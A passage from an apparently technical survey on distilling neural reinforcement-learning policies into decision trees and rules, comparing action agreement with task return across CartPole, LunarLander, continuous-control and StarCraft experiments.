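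Dhebar's thesis also varies the number of training states. Trees fitted to 100 states had 82.8% agreement and completed 95% of episodes. With 500 states, agreement was only about three points lower, at 79.7%, but completion was 44 points lower, at 51%. With 1,000 states, agreement was 90.6% and completion was already 100%, so the final rise in agreement, to 92%, could not increase completion.

On MountainCar, Dhebar and colleagues report 91.2% agreement and 99% completion. Training on data with equal numbers of each action lowered agreement to 87.2% and raised completion to 100%. (The thesis gives 91.9% and 99.8%, then 88.7% and 100%, for the same comparison.) Most of the mismatches occur in a region of low velocity values where the original policy's three actions are closely intermingled. Dhebar concludes that some decisions matter little for control. Completion is a weak test of this in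 MountainCar, because a car that arrives at step 190 counts the same as one that arrives at step 110. The evidence from CartPole is stronger. The trees there earned the maximum return of 200, so their departures from the network cannot have reduced the return overall.

### The reversal in LunarLander

The regular training data for LunarLander contain 3,661 states in which the network fires no engine, 1,650 in which it fires the left engine, 3,779 the main engine and 910 the right engine. For the balanced data, the researchers stopped recording an action once they had 2,500 examples of it and continued with the others. The balanced set therefore has nearly three times as many examples of the right engine firing, and collecting them takes about 27,500 steps at the regular rate. The test states always came from regular recordings.

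| Maximum depth | Training data | Agreement, training states | Agreement, test states | Mean number of rules | Mean rule length | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Regular | 79.2% | 76.4% | 5.6 | 5.59 | 14% |
| 3 | Balanced | 69.8% | 66.6% | 4.4 | 5.79 | 42% |
| 6 | Regular | 87.4% | 81.7% | 34.7 | 4.94 | 48% |
| 6 | Balanced | 81.7% | 71.5% | 25.7 | 5.17 | 93% |

At either depth, trees trained on the balanced data had about ten points lower agreement on the test states but a much higher completion rate. Someone choosing among the four rows by agreement would pick the regular trees of depth 6, which land about half as often as the balanced ones. Agreement is a better guide when only the depth changes, because going from depth 3 to depth 6 raised both scores with either kind of data.

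In each row, agreement is an average over ten trees, while completion comes from the median tree. With 100 test episodes, random variation between episodes gives a margin of roughly ten points, far less than the gap between 48% and 93%. An unusual tree could still distort one row, but the reversal occurs at both depths. It also occurs in the thesis for depth-6 trees whose tests can have more than two outcomes, where regular data gave 79.4% agreement and 17.7% completion, and balanced data gave 71.1% and 89.5%. Among shallow trees of that kind, those trained on balanced data scored higher on both measures.

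Dhebar's explanation is that the regular data contain too few of the states that are crucial for landing. Since the network fires the right engine in only 9% of states, a tree that never fired it could reach 91% agreement and still be unable to correct its course in one direction. Balancing the actions works like a crude version of VIPER's weights, using an action's rarity to guess its importance. That guess can be wrong, as in MountainCar, where the rare action, chosen by the original policy in 5% of states, is to do nothing. Balancing there lowered agreement by four points and raised completion by one.

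The thesis doesn't report how much each disagreement hurts performance, or even a separate match rate for each engine, so the explanation can't be tested from its results. Part of the reversal may also come from how agreement is scored. The balanced depth-6 trees matched 81.7% of their own training states, where all four actions count equally, but 71.5% of the test states, where the two side engines together make up only about a quarter. Class-balanced agreement might have ranked the trees in the same order as completion.

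### Training on states the original avoids

Both kinds of training data came from the original policy's own episodes, so neither includes recoveries from mistakes that the original never makes. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) fitted trees to 30,000 labeled states from one of three sources: the original's episodes, random points in a box around the region it visits, or an iterative procedure much like DAgger. Each test in these trees compares a weighted sum of the variables with a constant. The table shows the smallest depth, out of ten tried, at which the mean return reached a set threshold.

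| Task | Original's episodes | Random points | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| LunarLander | None up to 10 | 2 | 2 |

For LunarLander, trees with two levels were enough when the data included states outside the original policy's usual path, but ten levels were not enough without those states. This supports Dhebar's view that the regular recordings lack something needed for landing, but it suggests that they lack states as well as rare actions, and balancing cannot supply states that the original policy never enters. The two studies also set different standards for success. Engelhardt and colleagues require a mean return of 200, while Dhebar's best-documented balanced tree, which has 26 rules and lands in 93% of episodes, had a mean return of 169.

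States from outside the original's path can also do harm. In MountainCar, random points led to deeper trees than the original's episodes did, and in Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing its tip upward, no tree fitted to random points reached the threshold. Engelhardt and colleagues plotted the MountainCar network's choices and found a large region where it pushes right but which its episodes never enter. Nothing in training pushed the network toward good choices there, and a shallow tree that copies those choices has fewer tests left for the states that matter. The iterative method avoids this problem because it adds only states that some tree has reached.

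The choice of states is not enough on its own. When Engelhardt and colleagues used the iterative method with ordinary one-variable tests, no LunarLander tree of up to ten levels reached the threshold.

### Re-optimizing the rules for reward

In the next stage, Dhebar and colleagues keep all of a fitted tree, or only its top part, including the variables and powers in each test. An evolutionary algorithm then readjusts the weights and constants to maximize the tree's mean return over 20 episodes, rather than to match the original policy's actions.

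They applied this to the 26-rule LunarLander tree and to smaller trees cut from its top. The network has 4,996 parameters, a mean return of 247 and a completion rate of 94%.

| Rules kept | Return before | Return after | Completion before | Completion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1,676 | −134 | 0% | 48% |
| 4 | 43 | 231 | 51% | 96% |
| 7 | 54 | 235 | 82% | 99% |
| 13 | 56 | 183 | 79% | 93% |
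| 26 | 169 | 215 | 93% | 94% |

The four-rule tree went from landing about half the time to landing about as reliably as the network. Before this stage, the trees with four, seven and 13 rules had similar returns, although their completion rates ranged from 51% to 82%, so we can't infer a tree's return from its completion rate.

In CarFollowing, the fitted trees agreed with the network in 96.5% of test states and completed every episode even before re-optimization. One of them earned 173,870 points on average, practically the same as the network's 173,750, and re-optimization raised this to 179,710. In the example that Dhebar plots, the re-optimized tree also holds the 30-meter gap more closely than the network does. The tree is a better controller, but someone who used it to predict the network's driving would expect a steadier gap than the network keeps.

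### Do the rules still explain the original?

Dhebar argues that because the rules were trained on the network's decisions, they "can also provide an explanation of the working of the black-box policy." For the trees before re-optimization, the agreement scores partly support this claim. A CartPole tree predicts the network's action in about 92% of the states the network visits. But even if they land well, the balanced LunarLander trees of depth 6 mispredict the network's action in more than a quarter of states.

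A good prediction rate does not show which variables the network uses. The CartPole rule above leaves out the cart's velocity, and its success shows that a controller can do without that variable. The network may still rely on velocity, either in the 8.55% of states where it disagrees with the rule or in states where the two happen to choose the same action. The rule is also easy to misread. Dhebar says it pushes left whenever the pole leans strongly left and is falling left. But when φ and ω are both at their minimum of 1, the printed formula pushes right if the cart is more than about 0.36 units to the right of center.

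After re-optimization, there is less reason to treat the tree as an explanation of the original policy, because the new objective doesn't reward matching it. Agreement may have fallen, or it may have risen if the original policy acts well in the critical states and tuning for return led the tree to the same actions. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports agreement for any re-optimized tree, although the researchers could have measured it by running each tree once over the recorded test states.

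The thesis does print the rules of another four-rule LunarLander tree before and after this stage, and notes that their basic structure stays intact. It has to, since the algorithm may change only the numbers, but those change enough that the tree's decisions may change too. In one test a weight shrinks from 0.16 to 0.0013, and in the test at the top of the tree another goes from 0.79 to 0.12. Suppose a craft is 0.3 units left of the landing pad's center and 0.05 above it, with no sideways speed and neither leg on the ground. Before re-optimization, the value in the top test is 0.93, above the limit of 0.85. Afterward it is 0.38, below the new limit of 0.80. The craft therefore goes down a different branch of the tree, though whether its action also changes depends on the tests further down.

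Engelhardt and colleagues use return itself to measure fidelity, arguing that it reflects fidelity in the regions relevant to solving the task, but their own results show why that is risky. On MountainCar with continuous force, the original policy earned 93.46, a tree with one test earned 94.22, and a tree of depth two earned 93.65. The researchers explain that deeper trees have more freedom to copy the original, including its slight flaws. If they are right, the deeper tree earned less than the shallower one because it imitated the original more closely.

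Dhebar's later experiments with jointed robot arms separate the surrogate further from the original network. The task is to swing the tip of a hanging arm up to a given height, using one motor that can turn either way or apply no torque. For an arm with five links, the fitted trees agreed with the network in about 69% of test states. After re-optimization, one of them never chose "no torque" in 10,000 steps of its own episodes. Dhebar then removed the branches it never used and relabeled each remaining leaf with the action the tree had taken most often there. This left a single test on two of the ten state variables, with labels that came from the surrogate's own behavior and no longer directly from the network's recorded actions.

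For an arm with ten links, one re-optimized tree raised the tip by turning the motor the same way throughout the plotted episode. Such trees completed 96% of episodes, compared with 86% for the network. Learning that constant torque can work is useful for understanding the task, but it doesn't show when the network reverses the motor or switches it off.

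## Continuous control: small errors that ruin return and large ones that do not

The motors in the last examples could turn one way, turn the other way or rest, so two policies often chose exactly the same action. Most robots take a force or torque that can be any number in a range. If the original policy applies a force of 0.3127 and the surrogate applies 0.3126, an exact comparison counts this as a disagreement, although the two forces have practically the same effect. A decision tree with 100 leaves can output at most 100 different forces, so it will almost never match a network exactly, however well it imitates the network.

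Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that more data does not produce exact matches. They consider policies that map a state between 0 and 1 to an action that changes no faster than the state does. A learner given n error-free examples can get within about 1/n of the right action, but its expected rate of exact matches on new states is still zero. The guarantees for discrete actions all start from a match rate, including the one by Foster and colleagues that doesn't grow with episode length, so they are of no use here. One could count two actions as equal if they are within some tolerance, but the remaining differences can still grow during a run.

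### What squared error leaves out

Mean squared error measures how close the actions are, but it keeps only the size of each error. Take a system in which x is the distance from balance, u is the force, and

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t .$$

Without control, the system's displacement from balance, x, doubles at every step. The original policy applies u = −1.05x, which leaves 0.95x, so the system gets 5% closer to balance each time. One surrogate corrects slightly too weakly and another slightly too strongly. Episodes start equally often at x = 0.01 and x = −0.01 and last 200 steps, but end early in failure if x goes beyond 1 or −1.

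| Policy | Force | Next state | Mean squared error on the original's states | R² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.05x | 0.95x | 0 | 1 | Settles |
| Weak surrogate | −0.95x | 1.05x | 0.00000005 | 0.99 | Fails after 95 steps |
| Strong surrogate | −1.15x | 0.85x | 0.00000005 | 0.99 | Settles faster |

In every state, both surrogates are off by one tenth of x, so no measure based on the size of the error can distinguish them. The outcome depends on the direction of the error, because pushing too weakly turns a 5% reduction in x into 5% growth. Testing the weak surrogate on the states it reaches itself raises its mean squared error about 20,000-fold, since x gets much larger there. R² stays at 0.99 because the original's actions on those states are larger in the same proportion.

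Squared error also gives an error the same weight whenever it occurs. While the weak surrogate is in control, one extra error of 0.001 grows to about 0.08 over the next 90 steps. The same error on the last step moves the system by only 0.001.

It also matters whether the errors stay in the same direction. Suppose a cart's position is the sum of its moves, and a surrogate's move is off by 0.01 at every step. If the error is always to the right, the cart is one unit out of place after 100 steps. If the errors alternate between right and left, the cart is never more than 0.01 out of place. The mean squared error is 0.0001 in both cases.

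Errors on the original's states do limit the loss of return if the surrogate damps disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues derive such a limit from the performance difference lemma, which in terms of return becomes

$$G_\pi-G_{\hat\pi}\;\le\;L\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[\lVert\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_t)\rVert\big].$$

Here L is the most that later rewards can change per unit of change in one action, if the surrogate acts from then on. Suppose each step's reward falls by one point per unit of distance from balance. Under the strong surrogate, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to 0.85, then 0.72, and so on, so L is at most 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7. Under the weak surrogate, the same disturbance grows by 5% a step, and its effects add up to more than 300,000 over 200 steps if nothing ends the run sooner. The original's states and the error sizes are the same in both cases, so finding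 L requires knowing how the surrogate responds once it has left the original's path.

### Nine control tasks with continuous actions

The ORCAID experiments by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues show how often this matters. Like the trees of Engelhardt and colleagues, ORCAID divides the state space with oblique tests on weighted sums of variables. It fits a linear formula for the action in each region, then merges neighboring regions when one formula works for both. One of its rules for swinging up a pendulum sets the torque to 6.07 − 4.94x − 4.66y when 0.24y + 0.97ω ≥ 0.60 and 0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89ω ≥ 0.87, where x and y are the tip's coordinates and ω is the angular velocity.

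An agent usually spends most of its time in a few kinds of states, which would dominate the fit. The researchers therefore cluster the recorded states, pick cluster centers at random, add noise, and compute the original policy's action at each resulting point.

They compared ORCAID with three other surrogates on nine tasks, from MountainCar to simulated running robots. One was an ordinary decision tree, which outputs a constant force in each leaf. Cubist, like ORCAID, fits a linear formula in each region, but its conditions test one variable at a time. RuleFit uses one linear formula for the whole state space and adds a correction wherever certain rules apply. All four used the same DAgger-like procedure. Each figure below averages nine runs, and the ± values are standard errors.

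| Task | Surrogate | Mean squared error, in thousandths | Return, as a percentage of the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Cubist, 1 rule | 17 ± 1 | 101 ± 5 |
| Inverted pendulum | Cubist, 2 rules | 12 ± 1 | 63 ± 9 |
| Inverted pendulum | Decision tree, depth 4 | 10 ± 2 | 46 ± 4 |
| Inverted double pendulum | ORCAID, depth 3 | 12 ± 0 | 103 ± 1 |
| Inverted double pendulum | ORCAID, depth 4 | 10 ± 0 | 93 ± 10 |
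| Inverted double pendulum | Cubist, 120 rules | 12 ± 1 | 69 ± 14 |
| Inverted double pendulum | Cubist, 150 rules | 11 ± 1 | 57 ± 6 |
| Hopper | RuleFit, 28 rules | 77 ± 2 | 85 ± 3 |
| Hopper | Decision tree, depth 18 | 56 ± 2 | 17 ± 3 |

(The caption of the table that collects the main results inverts the return ratio. The text defines it as the surrogate's return divided by the original's.)

In the inverted double pendulum, two poles hinged end to end stand on a cart, and the policy must keep them upright by pushing the cart. ORCAID with three levels and Cubist with 120 rules both have a typical error of about 0.11 in the force. ORCAID earns as much return as the original policy or slightly more, while Cubist earns about 69% as much. Cubist's figure is uncertain because it comes from nine runs, with a 95% interval from about 37% to 101%. However, Cubist earned between 47% and 69% at all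 seven sizes the researchers tried. With 150 rules, its error was slightly lower than that of three-level ORCAID, and the interval for its return was narrower, from 43% to 71%.

Adding a fourth level to ORCAID lowered the error from 0.012 to 0.010. The mean return fell by ten points, which could be chance, but its standard error rose from 1 to 10. With nine runs, that implies the standard deviation between runs rose from about 3 points to about 30, so at least one of the four-level versions probably did much worse than the rest. For ordinary trees on this task, increasing the depth from 4 to 20 cut the error from 0.073 to 0.042 but left the return at 5%.

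The clearest reversal is in Hopper, where a one-legged robot must move forward without falling. RuleFit has an error more than a third larger than the decision tree's, but its return is five times as high.

Error still helps predict return in many of these experiments. On the half-cheetah task, deeper trees cut the error from 0.170 to 0.072 and raised the return from −3% to 47%. Error predicts return less well when the surrogates have different forms, or when a small mistake can make something fall over. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues conclude that lower error does not necessarily bring higher return, because errors can compound. They suggest that the double pendulum is hard for the other surrogates because small changes in force greatly affect its stability.

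The form of the surrogate may explain part of the gap. With a single rule, Cubist is one linear formula, so the force it outputs increases smoothly as the pole leans further. A tree outputs the same force throughout a region and then jumps to another value. On the pendulum swing-up task, three-level ORCAID models earned 92% of the original's return with linear formulas and 78% without them. The researchers don't report the direction or timing of each surrogate's errors, so we can't tell how much of the difference in the table comes from smoothness.

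### Exponential growth, even in a stable system

In the example with x and u, errors grow because the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can be unsafe even in a system that settles by itself.

They assume a strong form of stability. Start two copies of the system in different states, x₁ and x′₁, and feed them different actions, u<sub>k</sub> and u′<sub>k</sub>. The gap between them must satisfy

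$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert,\qquad \rho<1 .$$

Any difference in the starting state or in an action therefore shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The condition must hold both when nothing controls the system and when the original policy does. That policy is deterministic and smooth. The learner gets recordings of n episodes, doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and can't query the original policy.

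The theorem concerns learners that return smooth policies which choose each action from the current state alone, possibly with noise whose distribution is the same in every state. In some families of tasks, such a learner can reduce its policy's total action error on the states the original policy visits to an ε that shrinks with more data. But for any such learner, some task in the family makes the cost its policy incurs when run at least a constant times 1.05<sup>T</sup>ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may bend. The factor 1.05<sup>T</sup> is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

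The reason is that two systems can look the same in the recordings but need different corrections. The following pair of systems comes from the proof, with its one free parameter set to 0.2. The state has two parts, p and q, and the policy outputs two forces, u and v.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.2p + 0.3q + u | −0.95p + 0.3q + u |
| Next q | −0.3p + 0.6q + v | 0.6q + v |
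| Original's u | −1.2p − 0.3q | 0.95p − 0.3q |
| Original's v | 0.3p | 0 |

Without control, both systems settle. In System 1, p would grow by 20% per step if q stayed at zero, but a positive p drives q down, and a negative q then pulls p back.

Each original sets p to zero in one step. If the recorded episodes start with p at zero, it stays there, and both originals output u = −0.3q and v = 0. The recordings therefore show how to respond to q but not to p.

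A learner that copies the recordings therefore uses u = −0.3q + ap, where a is a guess. The term −0.3q kept System 1 stable by cancelling the pull of q on p. Now p is multiplied at each step by 1.2 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.95 in System 2. To keep p from growing, a must be below −0.2 in System 1 and above −0.05 in System 2, so no value is safe in both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, lets p grow by 7.5% per step in either system, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

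p can grow only if it is nonzero. In the full construction, half of the episodes begin in a separate region where the original policy's action follows a complicated curve. No finite set of recordings determines that curve exactly, so the learner's first action makes p slightly nonzero.

A policy that always applied zero force would be safe in both systems but would match the recordings badly. Simchowitz and colleagues found the same conflict when they trained networks on a task built this way. During training, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error in the networks' own runs rose. Random forces did better over a long run than any of the policies they trained.

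The result is worse if the system is unstable without control. For some tasks with enough state variables, every method that learns only from recordings of the original policy has errors that grow like 2<sup>T</sup>, up to a ceiling, even if the policy it learns is not smooth, is random or depends on past states.

Unlike this learner, people who distill a trained policy can usually query the original. Querying it once at p = 0.1 and q = 0 would distinguish the two systems, since u is −0.12 in System 1 and 0.095 in System 2. The 1.05<sup>T</sup> theorem also doesn't cover ordinary decision trees, whose actions jump from one leaf to the next. These results mean that a small error on recordings of the original doesn't guarantee a good return, but they don't imply that a surrogate trained with DAgger will fail.

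Which states the recordings cover matters as much as how many recordings there are. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the original's own states are spread smoothly enough in all directions, the error of behavior cloning over a run grows roughly in proportion to T, not exponentially. Noise can supply some of that spread. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add noise to the original's actions as it runs the task but record the actions without the noise, so the data include its recoveries from small deviations. If the policies and the system are smooth, combining these episodes with undisturbed ones guarantees that the error does not grow exponentially, even for systems that are unstable on their own. On the half-cheetah task, this method worked about as well as DAgger, although the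 researchers collected all the data before training began.

### Similar errors, different success rates

Action chunking can also limit the growth of errors. Many robot policies use it, predicting a sequence of actions, or chunk, from one observation and carrying out several of them before the next observation. The policy can't correct its mistakes while a chunk runs, but they fade if the system settles by itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for such systems and under further conditions on the learned policy, long enough chunks keep the error of the whole run within a constant multiple of the error on the original's states, regardless of T. The half-cheetah does not settle by itself, and chunking made imitation much worse there.

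They also trained networks for a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, and varied only how many of the predicted actions the arm carried out before the next observation. Carrying out slightly more actions between observations greatly improved the success rate. The trained weights, and therefore the predictions for any given observation, were the same throughout.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compare prediction error with success on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, each with 50 human demonstrations. The original is a person, and the imitators are large networks, not readable surrogates. The researchers trained a network to predict 20 actions at a time, then had it carry out either ten actions or one before getting a new observation. In several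 tasks, the two versions had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, but the ten-action version succeeded much more often. Across all 90 tasks, average success was 68.9% for policies that predict and take one action at a time and 89.2% for policies that use chunking.

Lazzati and colleagues tested whether chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions, and so the number of chances to go wrong. They built delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, yet they succeeded 94.0% of the time on Libero-90. They argue that the older observation helps because the policy's own errors have had less time to affect it. In their worst-case analysis, errors over T steps can grow like 2<sup>T</sup> for an ordinary policy, but at most like (k+1)<sup>T/k</sup> for a policy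 with chunks or delays of k steps. For T = 20 and k = 10, these are about 1,000,000 and 121.

On a second set of four tasks, called Robomimic, a well-chosen delay gave lower prediction error than chunking, but the best delayed policy succeeded less often than the best chunked policy on every task. On tool-hanging, the rates were 51.6% and 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to a chunked policy's use of many delays, which works like averaging several predictors. When they picked a delay at random for each step, success on tool-hanging rose to 71.8%.

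Some of chunking's advantage comes from the human demonstrators, who pause before changing direction, for example to make sure they have gripped a handle. A policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long the pause has lasted. A trained network that chooses each action from the current state doesn't pause in this way, so chunking may help less in imitating it.

### A perfect return with a jittery force

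A surrogate can also behave visibly differently from the original without losing any return. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) distills a network that balances a pole on a cart by applying forces between −3 and 3. The network earns 1 point for each step the pole stays within about 0.21 radians (12 degrees) of vertical, up to 1,000 steps. It scored 1,000 in every test episode, holding the pole almost still with small, smooth forces.

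The surrogate is a decision tree of depth 7. Besides the four state variables, it uses the sum of the pole's angle and a multiple of its angular velocity, so a single test can account for both where the pole is and where it is heading. The training data include runs in which the researchers added noise to the network's actions, so the tree could learn how the network recovers.

The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, so its return was also 1,000. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. To measure agreement, Al-Tamari and Kadour compared the two policies' forces on the same recorded states. They describe the correlation as strong, with the tree's forces forming horizontal bands close to the line of perfect agreement, but they don't report mean squared error or R².

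When the tree runs the task, it switches the direction of its force rapidly, a behavior that engineers call chattering. The pole swings between two positions on either side of vertical instead of standing still. (The paper puts them at about ±0.5 radians, which can't be right, because an episode ends at ±0.21.)

The tree chatters because each leaf outputs a constant force. Suppose the pole leans slightly right and the network responds with a force of 0.05. If the tree's leaf for that state outputs 0.5, the tree pushes ten times too hard. The pole passes through vertical and leans left, where another leaf outputs −0.5, and the cycle repeats. Each error is large compared with the force needed, but the errors alternate in direction, so they largely cancel, as they do for the cart that errs right and left in turn.

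The reward can't register any of this, because a step with the pole upright earns 1 point regardless of the force. The network already earns the maximum, so no surrogate can score higher, and any surrogate that keeps the pole up for 1,000 steps scores the same. The reward leaves out several things that would matter on a real machine:

- **Energy.** If energy use rises with the square of the force, a steady alternation between 0.5 and −0.5 takes 100 times as much as a force of 0.05.
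- **Wear.** Rapid reversals strain motors, gears and joints. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the tree's signal could cause severe wear on physical hardware.
- **Steadiness.** A swinging pole earns as much as a still one, although the difference would matter if the pole were carrying something.

Adding a force penalty to the reward would separate the two policies, but by an amount that depends on the penalty chosen. With the invented forces above and a penalty of 0.1 times the squared force at each step, the network would have a return of 999.75 and the tree 975. The tree would still have 97.5% of the network's return, which many people would call a close match. Reporting the physical quantities themselves is more informative. Al-Tamari and Kadour propose two, the largest angle the pole reaches and the rate at which the force changes sign, though they give no figure for the second.

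The tree gives a fair idea of which way the network pushes and when it pushes hard, but it is misleading about how the network holds the pole near vertical. It predicts jerks where the network makes small adjustments. The pole is near vertical most of the time, but the predicted and actual forces there are both small compared with the full range from −3 to 3, so the mismatch adds little to the mean squared error.

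If the tree is to replace the network, Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes. But a filter also delays each correction, and the pole can fall if a push comes too late. The smoothed tree would therefore need a new closed-loop test, even though its rules had not changed.

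## Training a surrogate for return and training it for agreement

Researchers decide what a surrogate is for when they choose its training objective. Al-Tamari and Kadour tracked how closely their tree's forces matched the network's, but judged the tree mainly by whether it kept the pole up. Zhang and colleagues, who turn a tree into written explanations of an agent, fit it to the agent's actions alone. Two methods from 2021 and 2023 change the objective to address the gap between the two scores, one to favor return and the other to favor agreement.

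### Scoring each action by its advantage

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, replace the count of mismatches with the loss

$$\sum_{s\in D}\Big(-A^{\pi}\big(s,\hat\pi(s)\big)+\alpha\,\mathbf 1\big[\hat\pi(s)\neq\pi(s)\big]\Big),$$

where D contains states recorded from the original policy. With α = 0, only the advantage of the surrogate's action counts. This part comes from the performance difference lemma, except that the lemma averages over the surrogate's states and D contains the original's. Li and colleagues justify the swap for a tree of unlimited size with unlimited data, which would visit nearly the same states as the original. A small tree may not, so they add the penalty α for each mismatch.

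Unlike VIPER's weights, this loss depends on the action the surrogate takes. In the treasure problem, VIPER would select always-left, but the advantage loss with α = 0 selects always-right because moving right loses no return in any of the original's nine states.

The objective also changes how the tree grows. Suppose 100 recorded states reach one node. In 90 of them the original policy pushes left, and pushing right would lower the expected return by 0.1. In the other ten it pushes right, and pushing left would lower the expected return by 5. A tree trained for agreement labels the node "left" and mismatches ten states. The advantage loss is 10 × 5 = 50 for "left" and 90 × 0.1 = 9 for "right", so with α = 0 the tree labels the node "right" and mismatches 90 states.

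To choose a split, the algorithm sums the cost of each action over the states on each side. It then picks the test that best separates states where different actions have high costs, as measured by entropy. Minimizing total cost would fail whenever the same action has the lowest total cost on both sides of every possible split, because no split would reduce the cost and the choice would be arbitrary.

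Li and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot, Pong, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator. The CartPole returns below are averages over ten trees. The original policy earned 200.

| Maximum nodes | Behavior cloning | Advantage only | Advantage with mismatch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 175.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
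| 15 | 176.9 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

Without the penalty, the smallest trees drop the pole almost at once. Matching the original therefore also helps return, because it keeps the tree near the states for which the recorded advantages are valid. Across the three classic tasks and six sizes, some version of the new method had the highest return in 15 of 18 comparisons. That count overstates the method's advantage, because four versions competed against three older methods, and the researchers chose α from five values based on return. On Acrobot, behavior cloning also beat the original's return of −102 at every size, so high returns there don't show close imitation.

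For Pong, Li and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of states visited by the tree and by the original policy, where zero means the distributions are identical. The distance was 0.087 for their tree and 0.345 for VIPER's, at about the same return. Their tree therefore reaches game positions more like the original's, but the distance doesn't measure how often it chooses the same action. Similar positions also don't guarantee a good score, since a version of VIPER trained only on recordings of the original had about the same distance as their tree but scored −7.6, while their tree scored 21.

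In the fighting game, the penalized advantage tree averaged 195 points, the behavior-cloning tree 188 and the network 194, with standard deviations of 12 to 19. The advantage tree chose its attacks mostly by the stage of a combination of blows, while the behavior-cloning tree relied more on distance and available energy. Li and colleagues consider the advantage tree's explanation more reasonable because combinations win fights. That is a reason to expect a good player to track combinations, but the network may rely on something else.

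### Rewarding a match with the original

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing methods favor reward over fidelity. When the surrogate and the agent choose different actions, the surrogate's rule gives a reason for something the agent didn't do. VIPER penalizes mismatches only slightly in states where the choice of action has little effect on reward, but an explanation can be wrong in those states too.

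Their method, FIPE (Fidelity-Induced Policy Extraction), subtracts a penalty from the return when it evaluates a surrogate:

$$\tilde R_t=U_t-\eta\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\hat\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2 .$$

U<sub>t</sub> is the discounted return from step t onward, and η sets the importance of fidelity. The penalty is 0.01η if a tree always takes an action to which the original policy gives a probability of 0.9, and 0.81η if that probability is only 0.1.

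A standard fitting algorithm still produces the trees. In each round, a mixture of the original policy and the current surrogate plays to generate more data, and the researchers fit a new tree to the enlarged dataset. They keep the new tree if its penalized return is higher than the previous tree's. They store at most ten of these trees in a library and rank them through repeated small tests.

Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty cannot reduce return in the long run, because it shrinks to zero as data accumulate. This argument requires a surrogate that can match the original policy, and a tree with too few leaves cannot do so.

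The FIPE experiments use battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the original policy is a network trained to control a team. In "3m", three marines fight three others, and in "8m", eight fight eight. The reported results include win rates and plain agreement with the network.

| Surrogate | 3m: wins | 3m: agreement | 8m: wins | 8m: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
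| VIPER, tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE, tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbors | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In the smaller battle, FIPE's tree improved on both agreement and wins. The fidelity term may not be the only cause, since FIPE also selects among its candidate trees differently from the older methods.

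In the larger battle, agreement stayed between 76.5% and 79.1% while the win rate ranged from 0.7% to 78.8%. The surrogate with the highest agreement won only 24% of its battles. Changing the form of the surrogate raised the win rate far more than the fidelity term did, but it made the surrogate harder to read. A nearest-neighbor model chooses actions by comparing the current state with stored examples, and a support vector machine typically uses a weighted comparison with many of them. Such comparisons are hard to follow when a state has dozens of variables.

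### Combining the two aims

Later methods often pursue both aims. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, train a linear surrogate to maximize

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\hat\pi}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]-\eta\sum_{s,a}\big(\hat\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2 .$$

The researchers derive the two terms from a lower bound on the surrogate's return, in which the distance between the policies limits how far the states the surrogate visits can drift from those the original visits. The bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible return is 100, but the constant that multiplies the squared distance is 495,000. In practice, they set η by hand, to 0.01 or 0.001.

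Their pendulum experiment shows when adding an advantage term helps. They gave the policy 100 numbered actions spaced along two cycles of a sine wave, so that about four actions produce nearly the same force. Action matching treats these as different choices, even though their advantages are nearly equal. Adding the advantage term raised the mean return and reduced its variance. On MountainCar, where small errors do little harm, imitation alone was enough.

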